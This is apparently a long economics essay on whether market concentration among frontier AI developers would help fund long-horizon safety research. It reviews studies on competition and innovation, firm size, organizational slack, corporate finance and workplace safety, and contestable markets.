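The effect of competition on innovation may also depend on the kind of rival. *Innovation gets a boost with the right competition*, a University of Michigan report on research into US firms, says that a 10-percentage-point rise in import competition from high-wage countries increased a firm's R&D spending by 7 percent and its patents by more than 5 percent. Imports from low-wage countries had different effects. One interpretation is that a technically equal rival encourages research more than one that competes on price. An AI developer faces both other frontier developers and firms that sell slightly older capabilities at a low price.

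The model fits AI badly in several ways. A leader in the model does no research, whereas leading AI developers keep training new AI models. Customers in the model spend a fixed amount, so a firm can grow only by taking sales from its rival, but the AI market has been growing fast. Schmutzler's *The Relation Between Competition and Innovation* studies a more general model, in which competition can raise or lower research spending and is more likely to raise it for leaders than for laggards. In that model, competition is less likely to increase research when firms learn a lot from one another's results. In the 2005 model, faster copying makes competition more likely to increase research, because it keeps firms level. AI techniques spread quickly, so the two models could give opposite predictions for AI.

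The 2005 model also assumes that firms can raise money. In the middle column of the table, a level firm earns 0.032 and spends 0.059 on research. Under the fiercest competition it earns nothing and spends 0.08, or 16 percent of its sales. Investors must cover these losses in the hope that the firm will one day lead, much as they do in frontier AI. Profit in the model is therefore only a reward for success and never a source of funds, so the curve cannot support or refute the second premise of the case for concentration, that secure profits pay for slow research.

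### Goldstein and Salib's argument for some market power

The most direct application of this literature to AI is *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib. They argue that AI companies will probably not gain lasting market power, but that some of it might be useful if they did. They say that the Nobel-winning economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed that innovation is greatest in a "sweet spot", where firms face enough competition to push them to innovate but not so much that they can't profit from it. They suggest that AI may be near this point. On their account, about four firms lead, and any unusually high profits reward them for advancing. Followers then offer similar models within months, which removes those profits and gives the leaders a reason to advance again.

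Goldstein and Salib cite Aghion and Howitt's earlier growth model, a 1990 working paper published in 1992, for the sweet spot, but that model doesn't have one. Aghion and colleagues explain in the 2005 paper that it belongs to a group of models in which more competition always slows growth, because it reduces the profit from innovating. On its own, the earlier model would support much more market power than Goldstein and Salib want. To make their argument, they need the 2005 model and some evidence of where AI lies on the curve.

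That position is very hard to establish. The developer from the first section had rent of $0.3 billion on sales of $10 billion. If training and the return to investors count as costs, as they would in the British study's measure, its margin is 3 percent and its competition score is 0.97. That is past the British peak, where a little more market power would help. If only running costs count, the margin is 60 percent and the score is 0.40, which is far below anything in the British sample and on the side of the peak where more competition would help. The same accounts can therefore support either policy. A developer that loses money would score above 1, where the study has no data.

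The 2005 model gives more support to Goldstein and Salib's point about followers. Faster copying makes firms that are level do less research, because any lead they gain ends sooner. But it also brings firms level again more often, and in the example this effect is stronger. With Δ at 0.8, raising the copying rate from 0.2 to 0.3 lifts average innovation from 0.462 to 0.482.

Cavenaile and colleagues model industries with several large firms and many small ones, which resemble the AI industry more than a pair of firms does. They estimate that if small US firms had competed as strongly after 1994 as they did between 1976 and 1994, prices would have been closer to costs, but growth would have been 21 percent slower. Large firms would have innovated less because they expected less profit from it. This supports the view that some market power can help innovation. It also suggests that strong competition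 from followers may discourage the leaders, contrary to what Goldstein and Salib expect. However, AI followers such as Meta and DeepSeek are much larger than the small firms in this model, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to AI.

Even if competition in AI were at the level best for innovation, the argument would be about innovation in general. Goldstein and Salib are sympathetic to slowing AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they set that aside as a separate question from market power. They therefore do not claim that the level of concentration best for innovation is also best for safety.

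### Why the peak for innovation need not be the peak for safety

The 2005 model has only one kind of innovation, which lowers production costs by a fixed proportion. A safety improvement that customers will pay for could work the same way, because it would give a developer an advantage over an equally advanced rival. The model therefore gives some reason to expect that close competition encourages such improvements. A method that protects only outsiders earns the developer nothing at any level of competition, so the model does not predict a peak for that kind of work.

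The total can also rise while safety research falls. Suppose research follows the table's average rates, 20 percent of it goes to safety when competition is low, and firms cut this share to 15 percent at middle competition because they are focused on getting ahead. Total research then rises by 4 percent, but safety research falls by about 22 percent. These shares are invented, but the curve is so shallow that even a modest change in what firms study affects the amount of safety research more than the change in total research does.

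About half of the innovation in the model consists of laggards catching up with what leaders can already do, because in the long run, firms draw level as often as they pull ahead. In AI, this catching up would mean more developers could build systems with a given capability. Customers would benefit from lower prices, but if that capability were dangerous, more companies would have to handle it safely.

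The model also does not distinguish quick research from slow. A firm's chance of success in the next period depends only on what it spends now, so a firm that has worked on a problem for nine years is no closer to solving it than one that started yesterday. Long-horizon research is valuable because earlier work accumulates. The published formulas also assume that firms value a profit in ten years as much as the same profit today. Aghion and colleagues report that their results hold in simulations where firms are less patient. But a model in which past work does not improve a project's chances cannot show whether competition makes firms drop slow projects.

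The patent data have a similar limitation. Firms patent what they expect to be worth owning, so a patent count may miss a test for dangerous behaviour that a developer publishes for everyone to use. The British study found the same shape when it repeated its analysis with five-year averages, which helps account for delays between competition and patenting. But it still measures how many patents firms obtained, without distinguishing how long the research behind them took or whether it made anyone safer.

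## What the data show about firm size, concentration and research spending

Economists were testing Schumpeter's ideas on large samples of firms decades before the British patent study. They tested whether large firms do more research for their size than small firms, and whether firms in concentrated markets do more than firms in less concentrated ones. People often confuse these two claims, but they differ because a large firm may have a small share of a huge market.

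### Comparisons across industries

Large firms spend more on research in total, but above a certain size they generally do not spend a larger share of their sales on it. *Innovation, Firm Size and Market Structure*, a survey published by the OECD, concludes that R&D spending rises roughly in proportion to firm size above a threshold. The threshold varies widely between industries, and the reviews Gilbert summarizes mostly put it well below the size of the largest firms.

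The most detailed of these studies, *Firm Size and R&D Intensity* (Cohen, Levin and Mowery, 1987), used figures the FTC collected in the 1970s for each line of business within a company. This made it possible to separate the size of a business unit, such as a company's paint division, from the size of the whole company. Among 1,797 units that did research, the two measures of size together explained about 1 percent of the variation in R&D intensity, while the industry a unit belonged to explained nearly half. A company had to be $17 billion larger for its units' R&D intensity to be one percentage point higher, and this small effect depended heavily on seven unusual units. Without them, size explained less than a third of 1 percent of the variation.

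Larger units were more likely to do at least some research. Nearly all the companies in the data were among the thousand largest US manufacturers, so the study provides little evidence about start-ups.

The results for concentration are similar. Early studies tended to find the highest R&D intensity in moderately concentrated industries. In 1985, the same three economists reproduced this pattern, with a peak where the four largest firms held 50 to 60 percent of sales. When they added survey measures of how much useful science each industry could draw on and how well its firms could protect their innovations, most of the effect of concentration disappeared.

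Differences between industries can make a link between concentration and research misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that drug companies spend 15 percent of their sales on research and furniture makers spend 1 percent, because there is more to discover about drugs and patents protect them better. If the drug industry is also more concentrated, concentration will appear to encourage research, even though merging the furniture makers would not give them anything new to discover.

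The leading reviews of this literature reach similar conclusions. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, Cohen and Levin's *Empirical studies of innovation and market structure* (1989) concluded that scientific opportunity and appropriability clearly increase innovation but that the role of market structure is ambiguous. Evans, commenting on Cohen's *Fifty Years of Empirical Studies of Innovative Activity and Performance* (2010), says it found few robust results and ended by calling for more and better data.

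Even if the relationship is weak on average, it could be strong in particular industries. The OECD survey says that size or concentration can be associated with more innovation under certain conditions, including high sunk costs for each project, which training a frontier model certainly has. Gilbert also lists a 1985 study in which concentration was associated with higher R&D intensity where imitation was easy and lower intensity where it was hard. AI developers copy one another quickly, so that result would favor concentration in AI, but it comes from a single old study.

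### Why research grows with sales

Cohen and Klepper (1996) argued in *A Reprise of Size and R&D* that large firms can have an advantage in research even if they spend no more on it, relative to their size, than small firms do. A firm pays for a piece of research once but can apply the result to everything it sells, so a larger firm spreads the cost over more units.

Suppose every available research project costs $1 million. The best one cuts the cost of making each unit by $1, the second best by a further 50 cents, the third by 33 cents, and so on, with the tenth saving 10 cents. A firm funds every project that at least pays for itself.

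| | Firm selling 2 million units | Firm selling 10 million units |
|---|---|---|
| Projects it funds | 2 | 10 |
| Research spending | $2 million | $10 million |
| Saving on each unit | $1.50 | $2.93 |
| Saving on each unit per $1 million of research | $0.75 | $0.29 |
| Total saving minus research cost | $1 million | $19.3 million |

In the example, both firms spend $1 on research for each unit they sell, so spending is proportional to size, as in the data. The large firm gets less from each research dollar because its advantage leads it to also fund weaker projects that the small firm sensibly skips. This matches another common finding. Clancy, in *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation*, reports that small firms obtain more patents per employee and per dollar of R&D, even though they are less likely than large firms to seek patents for their inventions.

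Now suppose five small firms share the market instead of one large one. Together they still spend $10 million, so R&D spending data alone would show no difference. But if all five fund the same two projects, unit costs fall by $1.50 instead of $2.93. I think this would be the best argument for large firms in the literature if it didn't rest on some conditions that may not hold in AI.

The first condition is that small firms duplicate one another's work. If they choose different projects and license the results, the industry can get all the savings. A single firm may also struggle to pursue several approaches at once. Gilbert recounts that Intel pursued two competing microprocessor designs to keep its options open, then dropped one because doing both was too difficult. Similarly, a merged AI developer with twice the budget might not pursue twice as many approaches to safety.

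The second condition is that a firm bases how much research it does on its current sales. Gilbert reports that Cohen and Klepper found a weaker link between size and R&D in fast-growing industries and in industries where licensing was common. A young AI developer that expects its sales to grow tenfold has reason to fund projects that its current sales would not justify.

Cohen and Klepper found that the size of the business unit explained most of the variation in spending on research into production methods, and that the size of the whole company added almost nothing. Gilbert takes this as evidence against Schumpeter's view that a large company supports research by providing a more stable platform. If he is right, a rich parent company would add little to ordinary research on cutting costs. The finding does not show whether such a parent helps with research as far from any product as DeepMind's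 early work was.

Firm size may affect the kind of research as well as the amount. *Firm Size and the Nature of Innovation within Industries* (Cohen and Klepper, 1996) starts from the premise that a firm can sell or license a new product more easily than a better production method, and that a new product brings more growth. The value of a better method therefore depends more on the firm's current output than the value of a new product does. Consistent with this, the share of patents that cover production methods tends to rise with firm size. By the same logic, a large AI developer would have a particular interest in methods that make each of its billions of answers slightly cheaper or more reliable.

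### When research causes concentration

As in the British patent study, the causation could be reversed, because a firm that wins customers with a better product makes its market more concentrated. Gilbert thinks the evidence for this is much clearer than the evidence that market structure affects R&D.

In early commercial aircraft, neither size nor market power explained which firms did well at research, but success in innovation was the main reason some grew while others declined. In steel and cement, new production methods greatly increased the size a plant needed to be efficient, which left room for fewer firms. In some other industries, new products reduced concentration.

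Other changes can also coincide with a change in market concentration. US patents on dishwashers held steady at about 80 a year from 1975 to 1985, when three major companies supplied the built-in models, and then climbed to about 300 a year by 2004 as more suppliers entered. Gilbert concludes that the episode shows very little about the effect of competition, because dishwasher technology changed a great deal in those years and the European entrants brought new ideas with them.

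Industry-level and firm-level results can also differ. Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen studied British firms in the 1990s and found that more concentrated industries produced fewer innovations, but that within an industry, firms with larger market shares produced more. An innovation also raised a firm's stock market value more if the firm already had a large market share, which they interpreted as a sign of the pre-emption effect. They found no evidence that a firm's cash flow significantly affected its innovation, which casts some doubt on the premise that secure profits fund research. In US data, Cavenaile and colleagues found that innovation rose and then fell as a firm's sales grew relative to the rest of its industry.

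It is hard to tell whether a strong market position supports safety research just by comparing AI developers. If the developers with the most customers also do the most safety research, their market position may have paid for it. But skilled researchers may equally have produced both the popular models and the safety work.

### Competition from Chinese imports

A sudden rise in imports is closer to an experiment, because it can increase competition for reasons unrelated to how inventive domestic firms are. China's exports grew rapidly from the 1990s, much faster in some industries than in others.

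*Trade Induced Technical Change* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2015) studied firms in 12 European countries between 1996 and 2007. When China's share of an industry's imports rose by 10 percentage points, firms in that industry took out 3.2 percent more patents. They also increased their R&D, and jobs moved from less advanced firms to more advanced ones. Imports from developed countries had no significant effect, which is the reverse of the pattern in the University of Michigan report on US firms.

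Bloom and colleagues tested whether Chinese competition was the cause by using the end of import quotas on textiles and clothing after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The quotas dated from decades earlier and covered products unevenly: 77 percent of cotton fabric products, for example, but only 2 percent of wool ones. When the quotas ended, Chinese imports of the affected products rose by an average of 240 percent, so the firms that had been most protected faced the largest increase in competition. This method gave stronger results.

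The patent result has not held up well. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, pointed out that many patent applications from the later years were probably still pending when the data were collected, so recorded patents fell almost to zero for all firms. Between 2000 and 2005, average patents per firm fell by 94 percent both in the textile sectors most exposed to China (from 0.72 to 0.042) and in the others (from 1.97 to 0.11).

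Many firms had no patents, and zero has no logarithm, so Bloom and colleagues added one to every firm's count before measuring growth. With one added, the average for firms exposed to Chinese competition falls 39 percent, from 1.72 to 1.042, and the average for other firms falls 63 percent, from 2.97 to 1.11. This makes the exposed firms appear to have done better, although patenting actually fell at the same rate in both groups. Campbell and Mau also found coding errors in the one test that should have avoided this problem. After they corrected all the errors, Chinese competition appeared to reduce patenting.

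Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021) replied that the criticism concerned only their patent result, one of nine, and that the others covered productivity, computer use and the shift toward more advanced firms. That is a reasonable defense of the paper as a whole. But a firm can raise its productivity or buy computers without inventing anything, so the patent result matters most here, and it now looks weak.

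Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* that Chinese competition reduced innovation in the United States. They matched patents to companies listed on North American stock exchanges and followed them from 1991 to 2007. Rising US demand could have increased imports, so they isolated the part of the increase that also appeared in eight other rich countries, which more likely reflected changes in China. Companies' R&D spending fell by about 1 percent for each percentage point that Chinese imports gained in market share. Across several measures of exposure to Chinese imports, a typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation) reduced patents by roughly 10 to 14 percent.

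This study also had to adjust for earlier trends in patenting. Patenting had been booming in computers and stagnating in chemicals since before the Chinese imports arrived, and computers later faced far more Chinese competition. Without the adjustment, the harm to patenting is hard to see. Autor and colleagues found no similar decline in patents from universities and governments, which makes it less likely that there was little left to invent in the affected fields.

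They suggested that the results for Europe and the United States might differ because US industries were already past the peak of the inverted U. If Campbell and Mau are right, the results may not differ.

The US result gives some support to the premise that profits pay for research, since sales, profits and research all fell together. But research fell roughly in proportion to sales, so most of the effect came from companies shrinking rather than giving research a lower priority. The exceptions were companies that started out less profitable or with less capital per worker, whose patents fell even relative to their size. The closest parallel in AI is probably a weaker developer losing customers to cheap models. The study is less informative about two well-funded leaders competing to build the most capable model.

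### When Bell had to share its patents

A 1956 antitrust settlement provided a different test, because it let a dominant firm keep its income but took away control of its inventions. The consent decree ended a case accusing the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, of shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. Bell had to license all its existing patents royalty-free.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares later patents that built on Bell's with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies. According to a VoxEU summary of the same title, other companies' citations of Bell patents rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations, in the first five years. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

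The increase lasted, but it occurred only outside telecommunications. A plausible reason is that Bell still dominated the telephone business, so newcomers had few customers for telephone equipment even with free access to its patents.

The study shows that a dominant firm's patents can hold back useful work by others, and that a rule can remove this obstacle without breaking up the firm. For AI safety, an equivalent rule would require a leading developer to share its safety methods. But the Bell decree covered only existing patents, and a developer that expected to give away all its future results might produce fewer of them. The study also cannot show whether the monopoly was a good way to pay for Bell's research, because it measures only what others did with that research.

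### Long-horizon research

Like the British patent study, most of these studies do not separate long-horizon research from other work. A 1981 study by Edwin Mansfield, which Gilbert lists among the tests of both size and concentration, is an early exception. Mansfield found that the largest firms spent disproportionately more on basic research, though not on other R&D, but that concentrated industries spent less on basic research. If both findings are right, long-horizon research benefits from a large firm's resources but not from a lack of competitors, so a market with several very large developers might do better than a market with one. The evidence is old and only correlational, but it addresses the question more directly than most later work.

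*The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, found that scientists at large US companies published less in a range of industries between 1980 and 2006. Investors also came to value a company's scientific research less, while valuing its patents about as much as before. Companies still wanted inventions that came from science but had become less willing to do the science themselves.

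In an earlier version of their paper, Arora and his colleagues linked the decline to greater foreign competition from globalization and to companies' narrower range of businesses. The second explanation makes sense because nobody can predict where basic research will lead, and a company with many products is more likely to be able to use an unexpected discovery. They thought increased corporate secrecy was unlikely to be the main reason. Science had not become less useful for invention either.

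A third explanation is that rivals benefit from the results. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (2021), Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer linked about 800,000 company publications to the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when their rivals' inventions did.

Large companies' scientific publishing declined while market concentration, profits and R&D spending were rising across the United States economy. Cavenaile and colleagues note that all three have risen since the 1970s. This suggests that companies with money to spare will not necessarily spend it on long-horizon research. It does not prove that concentration failed to help, because national trends have many causes and foreign competition was also increasing.

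The finding about rivals is more favorable to concentration, because a company with fewer rivals has less to lose by publishing research. The same would apply to publishing safety methods that any developer can use.

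## Whether spare money and staff produce exploratory and precautionary research

Large US companies published less science in decades when profits were rising, so a profitable firm does not automatically do long-horizon research. Managers must first decide how to use resources the firm could do without. Richard Cyert and James March called these resources organizational slack in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They defined slack as the difference between what a firm has and what it must pay to keep its employees, investors, suppliers and customers from leaving. Later researchers usually use the term for money, staff or time beyond what the firm needs for its current output.

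Slack is different from rent. If the developer in the first section pays its entire $0.3 billion rent to shareholders, the rent creates no slack. A firm with no rent can still have plenty of slack if investors have just given it more money than it can use right away.

Some kinds of slack are easier to turn into research than others. Managers can redirect unspent cash to almost anything, but excess staff are less flexible. A company with too many salespeople, for example, cannot easily move them to interpretability research. Heubeck and Meckl (2023), in *Does board composition matter for innovation?*, call unspent cash "available slack," excess costs such as overhead "recoverable slack," and outside capital that the firm could still obtain "potential slack."

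Free time differs from cash and excess staff because employees decide how to use it. According to MIT ILP's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?*, 3M traces the Post-it Note to its 1948 decision to let employees spend 15 percent of their paid time on side projects. Google credits its similar "20% rule" with Gmail and Google Earth. But few companies have kept such a program for as long as 3M, and Google's commitment has reportedly varied.

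### How slack could pay for slow research

Cyert and March argued that slack pays for projects that a department strongly favors but that management would reject if money were scarce. Slack also lets a firm absorb the cost of a failure and continue a project for years without results.

The last of these effects matters most for long-horizon research, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a firm has a 20 percent chance of a bad year each year, and a project ends permanently in any bad year the firm has no reserve to cover. The chance of finishing the project then depends on its length and the reserve.

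| | One-year project | Five-year project | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| Reserve for one bad year | 100% | 74% | 38% |
| Reserve for two bad years | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A firm with no reserve can still do short projects fairly reliably, but it would be unwise to start a ten-year one, because a gap in funding could end the project for good. Heubeck and Meckl note that interruptions to research spending can halt the fragile flows of knowledge on which innovation depends. A safety team that breaks up in a bad year may be hard to reassemble.

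But the reserve also protects bad projects, and outsiders may be unable to tell them from good ones for most of the ten years.

### Jensen's free cash flow problem

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, gave the best-known argument that managers will waste spare money. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs, allowing for the return its investors require. Shareholders want this cash paid out to them, but managers would rather keep it because running a larger firm brings them more power, higher pay and more promotions to offer their staff. Competition usually limits the waste by threatening inefficient firms with failure. Jensen thought this discipline was often weaker in activities with high economic rents, which also generate the most free cash flow.

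His main example was the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, leaving the companies with high profits and too much capacity. They kept spending heavily on exploration, although estimates of the value of what they found ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for every dollar spent. They also bought businesses they did not know how to run. Mobil acquired a retailer, and Exxon acquired a maker of office equipment.

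This is a serious problem for the premise that secure profits fund slow research. The oil companies spent their spare money on projects with distant and uncertain payoffs, but those projects mostly made the companies bigger. An AI company whose managers had similar motives would probably build another data center before funding a small team to study whether models conceal their abilities.

Jensen's definition of waste also includes some valuable research. A safety method that protects only outsiders earns shareholders nothing, so by Jensen's standard a manager who funds it wastes free cash flow, however many people it protects. Jensen and the defenders of concentration agree that rents give managers discretion, but they disagree about how managers will use it.

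Jensen's remedy was debt. Lenders can take a firm to bankruptcy court if it misses its payments, so a firm with large debts has to pay out cash that its managers might otherwise waste. But the same pressure can make a firm cut precautions. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous for ordinary employees when a firm broke the conditions of its loans and its creditors gained more control.

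Jensen thought debt mattered less for fast-growing firms that have large, profitable projects and no free cash flow. Such firms must regularly ask investors for more capital, and investors can then examine their plans. A frontier developer that needs outside money to train its next model fits this description much better than a 1970s oil company. It has less money to waste, but it also has to justify its safety research to investors.

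### Evidence on slack and innovation

In *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, Nohria and Gulati (1996) tried to reconcile the two views. They asked managers in 264 departments of two multinational corporations how badly their department's work would suffer if it lost a tenth of its staff time or budget. Departments whose work would barely suffer were counted as having a lot of slack. Innovation was highest in departments with a moderate amount of slack.

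Their explanation combines Cyert and March with Jensen. More slack leads to more experiments, but it also weakens discipline over which experiments continue. In a companion article, Nohria and Gulati (1997) write that people with too little slack avoid anything whose success is uncertain, while with too much, they become complacent and controls grow lax.

Because the study compares departments within the same two companies, differences in market power between companies cannot explain the result. But managers judged their own departments, and two multinationals are a small sample to generalize from. A department may also have slack because its earlier innovations made its work easier.

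Later studies have mostly used company accounts. Heubeck and Meckl followed 93 companies from the Nasdaq-100 stock index, which includes many large technology firms, between 2010 and 2020. They found that R&D intensity rose with slack at first, then fell as slack increased further. R&D intensity peaked at 0.58 on their slack index, below the sample average of 0.84.

The index is a poor guide to whether the typical large technology company has too much slack. It includes overhead and working capital, each divided by sales, and R&D intensity is also divided by sales, so a fall in sales can raise all three without anyone starting a new project. The index also averages in several debt ratios as a measure of potential slack. As Heubeck and Meckl describe the calculation, a company with more debt scores higher, even though heavy debt usually makes it harder to borrow more. R&D intensity measures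 how much a company spends, so it cannot show whether slack makes research wasteful, which was Jensen's concern.

*A reexamination of the organizational slack and innovation relationship* grouped 437 manufacturers by their mix of kinds of slack. Firms with moderately high levels innovated most, and firms with low levels innovated least. In all of these studies, very little slack is bad for innovation. How much is too much is less certain, because the answer depends on how each study measures slack.

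In *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship*, a meta-analysis of earlier studies, Carnes, Xu and colleagues call the evidence on slack (spare resources) and company performance mixed. They argue that slack affects performance partly through the competitive moves it pays for. The meta-analysis is not about research, but it suggests that spare money could work against safety if an AI developer used it to release products faster than its rivals.

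### Whether financial health makes firms safer

Long-horizon safety research is both exploratory and precautionary. Studies of innovation measure exploration, the search for things whose value nobody yet knows. Precaution, such as replacing a worn valve, reduces the chance of a harm that someone already suspects, and evidence about it comes mostly from accidents and injuries.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. After adjusting for flight length, the airline's experience and other conditions, she found that a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early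 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

The relationship between profits and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. This makes it less likely that good managers produced both the high profits and the safe flights while the money itself had no effect.

Rose's estimates imply that the same rise in margin reduced accidents by roughly 14 to 19 percent at smaller airlines, but she found no clear effect at the largest. The accident data were too sparse to prove that the groups differed, but data on less serious incidents showed a clear difference. Rose suggested that large airlines may have had easier access to money, or that federal inspectors may have left them less freedom to cut safety. The difference matters for the case for concentration because a dominant AI developer would resemble a large airline more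 than a small one.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used much more data, with injury records from more than 25,000 workplaces belonging to 2,251 US firms from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the following year. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, this difference disappeared, while the link between debt and injuries remained. The evidence that debt harms safety is therefore stronger than the evidence that cash protects it.

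They then looked at three events that changed firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let US companies bring home foreign profits at a rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.
- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, some firms happened to have large debts coming due.
- Changes in the price of oil gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

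Injuries fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it. The estimates imply that a typical difference in cash flow (one standard deviation) changes the injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. After the tax cut and the oil price changes, the effect was larger in firms with more debt. Each test has weaknesses. For example, the oil test covered only 19 companies, and the workplaces affected by the credit crisis already had different injury trends. Still, three unrelated events are unlikely to all give the same misleading answer.

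The oil result contrasts with Jensen's finding that oil companies wasted an earlier windfall. Both could be right, because a company with more money than it needs may fix its machinery and also buy a business it cannot run.

Other studies suggest that being close to a financial target can be more dangerous than falling far short of it. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that 133 US airlines, studied from 1990 to 2007, were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, describes a similar result from Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel. Companies that just met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries than companies that beat them comfortably or missed them completely. A likely reason is that cutting safety spending can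 help a company reach its target when it is close, but makes no difference when it is far above or below it. A highly profitable AI developer could face this pressure too, if investors expected even higher profits.

### Applying the safety studies to AI

The airline and injury studies are fairly good evidence that firms under financial pressure cut safety, but they do not show that a rich firm will fund long-horizon safety research. Suppose a developer's existing safety tests cost $50 million a year. Raising its spare cash from $20 million to $50 million may save those tests. A further increase to $5 billion would not affect them, and managers could spend the extra money on anything.

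The type of safety also differs. Airlines and factories mostly know what to buy to improve safety, such as newer equipment, better maintenance and more training. There is not yet a reliable way to check an AI model's goals, so a developer would have to fund research that might fail.

Firms also bear much of the cost of the accidents in these studies. Insurers and passengers can penalize a dangerous airline, and workers may demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that each workplace injury reduced a firm's value by about $99,000, although they advised caution about that figure. A firm short of money may therefore skip precautions that would have paid for themselves, and more cash fixes that problem. But a precaution against harming strangers who cannot make an AI developer pay would not pay for itself, however much cash the developer has.

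The effect of spare money on safety depends on where the money comes from. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines, which sell at world prices that can rise suddenly. Higher prices gave the mines more money, but injuries and safety violations increased substantially. Slowing down to work safely costs more when each ton of metal sells for more. Injuries fell when the mines received more cash without production becoming more valuable.

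A boom in demand for AI is more like a rise in metal prices than a gift of cash. Market power has a similar effect, because it raises the margin on each sale. If a developer loses $1 billion of sales to a safety delay, it gives up $600 million of profit at a margin of 60 percent over running costs, but only $200 million at a margin of 20 percent. But a dominant developer might lose fewer sales, because its customers would have fewer alternatives. Dominance could therefore raise or lower the cost of delay.

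### How ring-fenced budgets differ from slack

Managers can use slack for whatever seems most important at the time, which makes it useful in an emergency. But this flexibility also means that safety research has to compete with every other use of the money each year. A ring-fenced budget is money that a rule or contract reserves for one purpose.

A reserved budget protects research better than slack does when a firm's income falls. Suppose the developer with $10 billion of sales reserves 1 percent of them, or $100 million, for long-horizon safety research. If sales then drop by a fifth and running costs fall in proportion, while training costs and the return investors require stay the same, its rent of $0.3 billion becomes a shortfall of $0.9 billion. Research that depended on slack would lose its funding. The reserved budget would shrink only to $80 million, although the firm would have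 to cut other spending or raise more money to pay for it.

A developer required to ring-fence research money might relabel work it was going to do anyway. If it already spent $70 million on projects that qualified, a $100 million requirement would add only $30 million of new research. A narrow definition of what qualifies would make relabeling harder, but it could also keep money in an approach that had stopped working. The requirement could instead fix the amount and let researchers choose the projects, much as 3M fixed the share of time and let employees decide how to use it. That would protect the research from budget cuts but not from the complacency that Nohria and Gulati describe, so someone would still have to judge whether the work was any good.

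A ring-fenced budget does not require a dominant firm. If a rule required every developer to reserve 1 percent of its sales, an industry with $25 billion in sales would set aside $250 million whether it had one developer or five. Five developers might duplicate some of one another's work, but they might also try more approaches.

How well research money is protected depends on who can remove the protection. Bell Labs had secure funding because regulators let AT&T collect it through telephone charges. A company can break a promise it has made only to itself, and outsiders would struggle to enforce a pledge such as OpenAI's in 2023 to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research.

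## How secure the profits of leading AI developers are

If a developer reserves a share of its sales for safety research, that budget shrinks when sales fall. The first premise of the case for concentration is that having fewer developers makes their profits more secure. In *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982), the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig explained why even a market's only seller can have insecure profits.

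### Contestable markets and sunk costs

In the theory of contestable markets, a single seller's profits depend on how easily another firm could replace it. A market is perfectly contestable if a newcomer can produce as cheaply as the incumbent, win customers before the incumbent changes its price, and leave without losing its investment. If the incumbent charges more than its average cost, a newcomer can undercut it, make a quick profit, and leave when the price falls. The incumbent can prevent this only by keeping its price at its average cost, which leaves it no rent.

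Airline routes were a favorite example, since an airline that gives up a route can fly its aircraft somewhere else. In practice, the threat of entry was a fairly weak check on airlines. *Hubs and High Fares* (Borenstein, 1989) found that an airline with a large share of the traffic on a route or at an airport could charge more.

Suppose training an AI model costs $1 billion, running it costs $1 per task, and customers want 500 million tasks. A single developer would have an average cost of $3 per task. Two developers that split the market evenly would each have an average cost of $5 per task, because each pays for its own training. The market is therefore a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than two. If it were also perfectly contestable, the single developer could charge no more than $3 per task.

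But training costs are mostly sunk, meaning a developer that leaves the market cannot recover most of them. The incumbent has already paid for its model, so it gains from any sale above $1 and will cut its price rather than lose customers to an entrant. If the two models are alike, the price falls toward $1 and the entrant loses most of its $1 billion. An entrant that expects this stays out. The incumbent can then charge $8, if customers will pay it, and earn a rent of $2.5 billion.

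Sunk costs have the opposite effect once several developers are in the market. None can recover its training costs by leaving, so each keeps selling at any price above $1. Goldstein and Salib give the example of two factories that could each make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. Competition would push the price down to the cost of making one more ball, so neither owner would recover the cost of its factory. A natural monopoly can therefore have one very profitable seller or, at least for a while, several unprofitable ones.

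### Why frontier AI might tend toward monopoly

Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the most capable models had the cost structure of a natural monopoly. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had cost an estimated $100 million or more, while answering one more question cost very little. Adapting one model to many uses, such as planning vacations and finding errors in code, was also cheaper than having separate companies build a model for each. The early leaders employed many of the few people who knew how to build such models, and a newcomer would have to pay extra to hire them.

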